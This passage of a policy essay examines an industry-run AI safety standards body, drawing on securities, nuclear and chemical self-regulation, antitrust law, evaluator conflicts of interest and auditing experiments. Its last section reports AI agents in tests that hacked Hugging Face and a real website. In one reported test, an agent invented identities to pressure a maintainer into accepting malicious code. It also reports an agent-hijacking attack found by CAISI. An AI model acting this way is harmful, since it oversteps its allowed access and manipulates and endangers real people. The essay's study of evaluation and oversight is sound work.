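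The NASD was much stricter with a group of small firms that were costing the dealers money. These firms used an automatic system, designed for small investors, to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The NASD gave priority to investigating them, restricted their use of the system and made it harder for similar firms to join. It could describe both this strictness and its leniency toward the dealers, who were its dominant members, as protecting the market.

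Before the SEC published its report, the NASD had followed the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman and moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the Nasdaq market. The SEC's settlement then required the NASD to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards, let professional staff decide which cases to bring, and spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The NASD sold Nasdaq over the following decade, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

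Christie and Schultz could discover that odd-eighth quotes were missing without the NASD's cooperation because Nasdaq's prices were public. SAFA's most important choices would be harder to detect. Outsiders could not tell that it had dropped a planned test, or turned away an auditor known for being strict, unless it published its drafts, its votes and its reasons for rejecting applicants.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

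The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 turned the public against the American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. By the end of that year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to its members' chief executives at a joint meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

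Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could close them all. If an accident's costs exceed the plant's own insurance, the law also requires the operators of all the other plants to contribute. The limit is now more than $150 million per reactor. Most of the companies were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a utility in Georgia could not win customers from one in Pennsylvania and had little to gain if that company's plant got a bad grade.

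Plants became more reliable, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per plant in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's influence had limits. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO only then helped push out the company's top executives, by sending its directors a severe letter. Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure works because the NRC backs it up.

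AI developers share one another's fate to some extent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Its author, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents of its own. But AI customers can switch to a competitor far more easily than a Pennsylvania household could change its power company, so an accident at one developer might help another's business.

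As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of five developers can spend $200 million a year on strict safeguards that lower its annual chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer responsible $1.5 billion. Each of the other four would also lose $1.5 billion through new restrictions and public distrust, but would gain $500 million from customers who switch, for a net loss of $1 billion. The safeguards are therefore worth $150 million a year to the developer that adopts them and $100 million a year to each of its competitors.

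| One developer's yearly gain or loss | The other four adopt safeguards | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts safeguards | +$350 million | −$50 million |
| It does not | +$400 million | $0 |

Each developer does best by skipping the safeguards, whatever the others do, yet all five are better off if everyone adopts them. This is the best economic argument for a body like SAFA, because members would have reason to want binding rules for themselves. They would also need a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable, which here means an expected cost of more than $50 million. If the body catches only one cheat in five, the fine must exceed $250 million. Bennett complained that FINRA's fines fall short of this kind of threshold.

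Now suppose the customers who switch after an accident are worth $2 billion to each competitor instead of $500 million. Each competitor then gains a net $500 million when another developer has an accident. A common standard would leave every member $250 million a year worse off, so the members would have no commercial reason to write a strict one.

American chemical manufacturers adopted a self-regulation program called Responsible Care a few years after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at an Indian pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly, relative to their industry, than companies that never joined. At the time, the program had no effective way to punish members that ignored it. Companies with poor records may have had more reason to join, but joining evidently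 did not make them catch up.

### What antitrust law asks of competitors who make rules

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. A state may replace competition with regulation, and people who carry out the state's policy are then immune from antitrust claims. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether this immunity applies when the state lets competitors regulate their own market.

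Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauticians and mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many of them did. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. It held that a regulator controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if it follows a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. A state official with no stake in the market must review the substance of particular decisions and have the power to overturn them. The three dissenters thought a state agency should be immune however the state staffed it, and worried that courts would struggle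 to decide when a board had too many practitioners.

The majority reasoned that people with a stake in a market may confuse their own interests with the public's, much like the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. The legislature had let dentists judge whether a cheaper competitor was safe, and nobody outside the profession reviewed their decisions.

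SAFA would have no state authority and therefore no immunity, so ordinary antitrust law would apply to it and to the companies behind it. In the *Hydrolevel* case, the Supreme Court held that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private standards body, could owe damages for what its volunteers did. By contrast, courts have shielded much of what securities self-regulators such as FINRA do because the SEC supervises them. By dropping government oversight, SAFA's founders would give up the best argument for similar protection.

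The legal risk depends on what SAFA does. Courts usually tolerate safety standards that have a reasonable technical basis and an open procedure. A 2004 law also limits damages against standards bodies that notify the government and give all interested parties a fair hearing, but it does not protect the companies that take part. An agreement to slow down development would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court would not accept a defense based on the dangers of competition itself. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

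Congress has created exemptions for emergencies before. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and federal officials attend the meetings. No one has tested whether an agreement about the pace of AI research would qualify. An exemption written for AI safety could use the same conditions, but it would have to distinguish between sharing news of a dangerous fault, which hurts nobody's business, and deciding whose model is safe enough to sell. If it covered those decisions too, it would protect the conduct that the Court refused to excuse in North Carolina.

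### Speed for some, exclusion for others

SAFA's sponsors can cite the government's record on AI. Axios reported that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. A private body could pay enough to attract the best researchers, buy the computing power for large tests and revise its tests every quarter. Hassabis made most of these points in July, when he still expected the federal government to oversee such a body.

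The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12. Their competitors were not part of those talks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. SAFA would reportedly leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of its first round of assessments but could apply its standards to them later, once their models were capable enough. They would then have to meet rules that their competitors wrote without them.

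Even a neutral rule could affect open-weight developers more than others. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the standards body to fix serious faults found after release. OpenAI can fix ChatGPT for every user at once, but nobody can do the same for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. This is a good reason to test open-weight models more strictly before release, but stricter tests could also serve companies that want fewer free alternatives to their products. Hassabis proposed seats for open-source representatives on the body's board, which would at least let them question the reasoning behind a rule before it took effect.

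Nvidia and Meta object to the plan itself as well as their place in it. Huang disputes the need for it, and said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no basis in science. If he is right, a body able to coordinate a slowdown would delay useful products to prevent a danger that does not exist, and the companies already in the lead would benefit most. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Both men also have business reasons to oppose the plan. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and benefits when many of them are building quickly, while Meta competes with all three sponsors.

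Other critics think the plan is too weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but called for independent compliance audits and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a race between a few unrestrained companies will produce the worst outcomes, and that those companies cannot be the ones to restrain it. Amodei had compared the evaluators Anthropic was inviting into its offices to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

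*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set the standards. The regulator would consult industry, government analysts and independent researchers, and it could never set a standard lower than one already in force. That would stop companies from lobbying to weaken a rule once they found it expensive. But tests for frontier models go out of date quickly, and a rule that can only get stricter might preserve a requirement that no longer makes anyone safer.

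### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has asked for more government involvement than Hassabis. In July, he wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture".

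The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. On that theory, Sacks's charge is plausible. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and Amodei says it has already begun to follow several of his principles voluntarily. A law requiring them would therefore change little at Anthropic while forcing others to catch up. The cost of a resident team of evaluators would also burden small developers most, as a fixed testing fee does.

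However, some of the principles would probably restrict Anthropic more than its smaller competitors. A limit on self-improving AI matters most to companies that are close to building it, and slowing the leaders gives other companies time to catch up. The administration that Sacks advises has also moved in a similar direction on one point. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended embedded evaluators, or something close to them, for the whole industry. Amodei's motives may well be mixed, but a better test of capture is whether each clause of a bill would burden his company more or less than a new competitor.

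Sacks said in July that a self-regulatory body for AI had merit and would be better than direct federal regulation, according to Kahn. That position is consistent if the main worry is government power, but harder to defend if the main worry is capture, because the companies would not need to capture a body they had founded. Federal agencies can also be captured, as when FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor. But a federal agency must normally publish its proposed rules, respond to objections, and defend its decisions in court if a company sues. SAFA would have to publish proposed rules and respond to objections only if its founders wrote those duties into its charter, and a developer it shut out might have no remedy except an antitrust suit lasting years.

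## Who may own, pay and choose the evaluator

If SAFA tested models itself, or if one of its three founders bought an established evaluator, few rules would stop the founders from judging their competitors' models. Most conflict-of-interest rules in AI focus more on an evaluator's ties to the company it examines than on its ties to that company's rivals.

### Rules about a competitor's stake

Article 31 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest ban. It applies to notified bodies, the certifiers that EU countries authorize to check products against EU rules. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose AI system it assesses and of "any competitors of the provider", so a Google-owned certifier could not assess OpenAI's system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgment.

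However, notified bodies assess only "high-risk" systems, and the Act lets companies assess many of those themselves, including systems for hiring and credit scoring. Outside certification is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as medical devices. Article 31 has applied since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 at the earliest, and EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028.

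General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate chapter of the Act that doesn't use notified bodies. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models must get independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

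AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI, has weaker safeguards against control by competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the group, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose model is under test, not control the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this rule would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of Anthropic's models. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose OpenAI's equity stake but would still allow it to evaluate those models.

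Bak-Coleman's reading fits the wording of section 2.2. A competitor that dictated an evaluator's findings might still breach another part of AEF-1, which Adan and colleagues summarize as requiring evaluators to control their own scope, methods and presentation of results. That requirement restricts what an owner may do but doesn't restrict who may own an evaluator.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. If it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require only disclosure.

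The AI Evaluator Forum has since taken a stricter position. Its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and calls for embedded evaluators that are not "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" and have no other significant business with them. This covers rivals as well as the company under review, because it refers to frontier companies in general. But the letter is not binding, and its ownership condition might not cover a minority investor. The condition on other business could matter more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to spin out an evaluation practice. If the two companies keep doing significant business together, the letter's terms would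 bar that practice from working inside OpenAI or Google.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial influence, and ownership by a rival would presumably violate that principle. But their detailed rules, like section 2.2 of AEF-1, are mostly about the company under audit.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require some AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and it could not make payment depend on the results. Under these rules, OpenAI could hire an auditor partly owned by Anthropic, even though Anthropic could not.

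The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill leaves most of the conflict rules for IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write them. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that it "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". A frontier developer is plainly part of that industry, so an IVO it controlled should fail this test. Whether an IVO with a 5% investor or a large cloud contract would pass depends on regulations not yet written. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on threats to the IVOs' independence.

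Kalkar and colleagues also report that Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" from frontier companies. If that phrase covers every frontier company, as their summary suggests, it would exclude an auditor owned by a rival. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists the Illinois law among those the federal bill is meant to displace.

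Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot program. Companies take part voluntarily and can use a certificate as evidence in civil cases, though it doesn't fully shield them from liability. The department could refuse an applicant owned by a developer, and it has good reason to examine ownership closely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, as a lenient certificate would if it helped a company in court.

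Accounts differ on whether California's SB 813 became law. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026, with a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". AI Frontiers reported that the bill, which it describes as a liability shield for certified developers, had failed.

| Rule | Could a frontier developer own the evaluator of a rival's model? |
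|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | No, but it covers only high-risk systems |
| AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman reads it | Yes, if the evaluator discloses the stake |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | No, but it has no legal force |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not in principle, though the detailed rules focus on the audited company |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits | Yes, because the ban covers only the auditor and its client |
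| FRONTIER Act, IVO licenses | Probably not, but the regulations will decide |
| Illinois | Probably not |
| Connecticut | The state decides whom to approve |

A ban on ownership also has to specify the largest stake it allows. A rule about control alone would have missed Meta's nonvoting stake in Scale AI, but a ban on every stake would cover anyone with an ordinary index fund, since those funds own a little of Google.

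### Shares, old jobs and new ones

An evaluator may employ people with ties to a developer even if no developer owns it. Under AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, people should withdraw from an evaluation if they or their immediate family members directly hold shares in the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues would apply a similar ban to lead auditors but let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and been paid partly in shares, which are hard to sell quickly while the company is private. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

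Both rules are about shares in the company under review, but an evaluator can also gain from shares in a competitor. Suppose an evaluator used to work at OpenAI, still holds $2 million of its shares, and now tests an Anthropic model. If a bad result for Anthropic raised the value of OpenAI by 1%, the evaluator would gain $20,000, which is not a trivial sum for most employees.

AEF-1's checklist requires the evaluator to report whether any of its staff on the project "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out people who have just quit, finished a consulting contract or received a job offer. Scientific journals usually look back several years. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

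In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. This shows a gap in the checklist, though METR evidently told readers more than the checklist required, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures. There is no sign that the job talks softened the result. That same month, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration of its research.

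A cooling-off period would close much of this gap by barring people from evaluating a former employer or taking a job at a company they have evaluated. Brundage and colleagues recommend both restrictions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on dedicated safety evaluations of frontier AI. If 15% of 300 such people came from a developer each year, a two-year period would keep about 90 of them from evaluating their former employers at any given time.

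Two American heart associations use a compromise, set out in rules that Bak-Coleman cites. An expert with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A tie counts as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit without leading it.

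### Donors and shared beliefs

Many evaluators rely on charitable donations to avoid taking fees from developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His second article replies that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

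An evaluator can truthfully say that it takes no money from developers and still rely on a donor whose wealth depends on one of them. Like an owner, that donor has a motive to want the evaluator to go easy on that company and hard on its rivals. But without donors, an evaluator might have to depend on money from the developers it evaluates. Publishing large donors' holdings in AI companies would show readers these conflicts of interest without cutting off the funds.

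Kalkar and colleagues are also concerned that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. This could lead every evaluator to overlook the same dangers, though it would not favor one developer over another. Adding evaluators from the same circles would not help much.

### The value of being invited back

A developer can reward or punish an evaluator without paying it. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need developers' cooperation to see future models, and may soften their findings to keep it. An evaluator that specializes in testing unreleased models has little work without that access. In the earlier decision rule, losing access would add to R, the evaluator's loss from failing a client, even if the evaluator charged no fee.

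Computing power can create the same dependence. Adan and colleagues note that an evaluator controls a grant for the funded period, whereas a company may be able to withdraw credits for using its models or computers. Developers and cloud companies offer such credits to researchers. If Google supplied the credits for a test of OpenAI's model, the evaluator might want to please Google as well as OpenAI.

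The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making access a legal right. A developer that denied its IVO the records and systems it reasonably needed could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the developer would still choose the IVO and could presumably hire a different one later, so it would keep some influence over the evaluator.

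### When telling readers is not enough

AEF-1 deals with many of these ties through disclosure, in the hope that readers who know about a conflict will discount the findings. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in the laboratory. Some volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who could examine the jars closely.

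Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the estimators weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 if they were. The estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they did worse than those who weren't told. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the expected discount, or because they felt less guilty after giving fair warning.

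These advisers were volunteers with no reputation to protect, so the result may not apply to evaluators who publish under their own names. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could turn down the conflict, most did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. AEF-1 might similarly lead an evaluator to refuse a rival's investment to avoid embarrassment, but it would do much less once the evaluator had taken the money.

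Readers also have trouble knowing how much to discount a conflicted evaluator's results. Suppose a neutral evaluator would fail 20 of 100 models, and one funded by a rival developer would fail the same 20 plus 10 more. A reader who knows about the funding can work out that a third of the failures are undeserved, if somebody has measured the bias, but still can't tell whether a particular failed model is one of the 20 or one of the 10.

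### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can try to remove a conflict of interest instead of having it disclosed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested several ways to do this at once in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to submit yearly audits by private environmental auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

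For these 233 plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent technical teams later visited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-check readings. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

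The researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in both groups, so the new arrangement changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors did the work.

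In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly through reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator later made random assignment its general rule.

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not which part of it was responsible. The back-checks alone may have made auditors honest, in which case the plants could have gone on choosing their own auditors. If random assignment was what mattered, the accuracy pay may have been unnecessary. Only the accuracy pay started later, and any improvement in the second year could also have come from auditors learning that the back-checks were real. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is probably too few plants per group for clear results.

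AI evaluations would also be harder to back-check than chimney emissions, which a second team can measure against a legal limit. Two competent evaluators may disagree about what to measure in a model. Some results can still be repeated, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Unlike the Gujarat program, the bill does not make such checks random or routine, so an IVO could reasonably expect to avoid them.

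### Who chooses and who pays

AI developers now usually choose their own evaluators, and pay those that accept fees. They would do the same with IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. The main weakness of this arrangement, which the credit rating agencies exposed, is that an evaluator has a reason to please whoever can hire it again. The bill's ban on paying for a particular result does not remove that reason. The immunity it gives IVOs may worsen the problem, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

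Brundage and colleagues would limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned equal fees from each would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI might need to be higher, or that auditors might need other lines of business.

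Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the independent assessments under the White House's AI accord with developers, and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer, but the question applies to any system in which the developer picks its examiner.

A regulator could choose the evaluator and bill the developer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already do this when it wants an outside expert to review a bank. The developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The main weakness is that the regulator must know enough to choose well and must resist political pressure to send a friendly evaluator to one company and a hostile one to another. Random assignment limits that discretion, but it requires a fairly large pool of evaluators who can do the same job. If only two organizations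 can test whether a model helps build biological weapons, a developer can still try to stay on good terms with both.

A pooled fund more fully separates paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund whose administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs. A separate body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. That would be simpler to set up, but an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income.

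The main weakness of a pooled fund is that whoever runs it gains the power developers had before. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests starting one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If those founders also decided which evaluators the fund paid, they would choose who evaluates their smaller competitors. SAFA's reported plan to decide which auditors are qualified would give its founders similar influence even if they never owned or paid an evaluator. Voluntary funds can also run short. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and depends on Meta to keep adding money to its trust.

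None of these arrangements removes a competitor's motive. In the decision rule, random assignment and pooled pay bring R close to zero, so an evaluator that had failed a client's model only above 14% would return to the neutral threshold of 10%. They do not change G, the gain from failing a rival, so a certifier owned by a rival would still fail the model at anything above 6%. If Google owned one of five evaluators in the pool, random assignment would send it an OpenAI model a fifth of the time. The auditors in Gujarat had no factories of their own, so the experiment did not test this problem. A pooled fund for AI would still need a rule like Article 31 on who could join the pool.

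### Insurers with capital at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. The insurer would examine the model or pay an evaluator to do it, then set the premium. An insurer that underestimated the danger would pay for the mistake out of its own capital, and one that exaggerated it would lose the customer to a cheaper insurer. Insurers would therefore have a reason to be accurate that a certifier paid by the developer lacks. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers would be natural employers of auditors, though they don't recommend any single way of paying for audits.

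The main weakness is that insurers have few past losses from which to judge rare catastrophes, and no insurer can pay for unlimited damage. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year. An examination that cost $10 million and halved that chance would save society $50 million a year on average but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

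Now suppose the model has a 1 in 5 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss to society is the same, but the policy covers all of the damage, and the same examination would save the insurer $50 million. Insurance therefore suits harms that are fairly common and small enough to cover. A government could promise to pay for losses above the policy's limit, which would protect victims but give the insurer no more reason to prevent those losses. Some insurers may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies.

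Insurance would not automatically keep competitors out either. Large companies often insure themselves through subsidiaries called captive insurers, and a developer that did so would again be assessing its own models. Insurers also invest their customers' premiums, often in shares, so an insurer with a large holding in Google might charge OpenAI too much. A law requiring insurance would need its own limits on insurers' ownership and investments.

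## Dividing the work of evaluation so that no competitor decides

A law could stop frontier developers from owning, paying or choosing the evaluators of other companies' models. But if it also barred developers' staff from any part in the evaluations, it would exclude the people who know most about these models. A dangerous model might then pass because the remaining evaluators lacked the skill to find the fault.

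### What outside evaluators have found and missed

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway uses these figures to argue for publicly funded independent labs, but they are also the best argument for letting developers judge one another.

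Computing power matters because a model may show a dangerous ability only occasionally. If a model breaks into a test network on 5% of attempts, an evaluator with enough computing power for ten attempts has a 40% chance of seeing it happen, and one with enough for 100 has a 99% chance. Skill also matters, because a developer knows which instructions, tools and settings get the most out of a model, and an outsider who doesn't may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

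Even so, government institutes have found serious faults that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing center, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

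From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help made some of the faults much easier for AISI to find. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits the center's work with security improvements at Anthropic.

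OpenAI chose what to include in its account, and the account doesn't show how many faults the institutes missed. But the institutes evidently found faults that OpenAI's staff had overlooked, and OpenAI contributed what it knew without judging a competitor.

AISI has also made serious mistakes. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity test that it ran 122 times in July 2026. In ten runs, AI agents acted against real people and organizations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agents to believe they could not solve the task by the intended route. The behavior began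 on July 25, and AISI noticed it three days later. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Developers have not done clearly better, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests and Anthropic took months to notice its incidents. Private evaluators have had trouble too. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test by the outside firm Irregular, because the site had the same name as a fictional company in the test. According to Axios's source, the companies had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. Dividing an evaluation between organizations creates this risk, so every handover needs a written agreement about who is responsible for what.

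Public testers are also short of capacity. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If AISI had been the only body able to test new models, developers would have had to wait or release them untested. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

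The expertise argument is therefore partly right. Outsiders need developers' help to see what a model can do, and a public body without enough skilled staff could end up approving designs it does not fully understand, as the FAA did. But this record contains no evidence that a developer must also decide whether its competitor passes.

### Eight steps, and what a competitor could do in each

An evaluation involves at least eight steps, and a competitor can be useful in one without having any part in the next.

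| Step | What a competitor can contribute | How it could bias the result | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hazards | Early warning of new dangers | Names dangers that only its rivals have | A public body that takes nominations from anyone |
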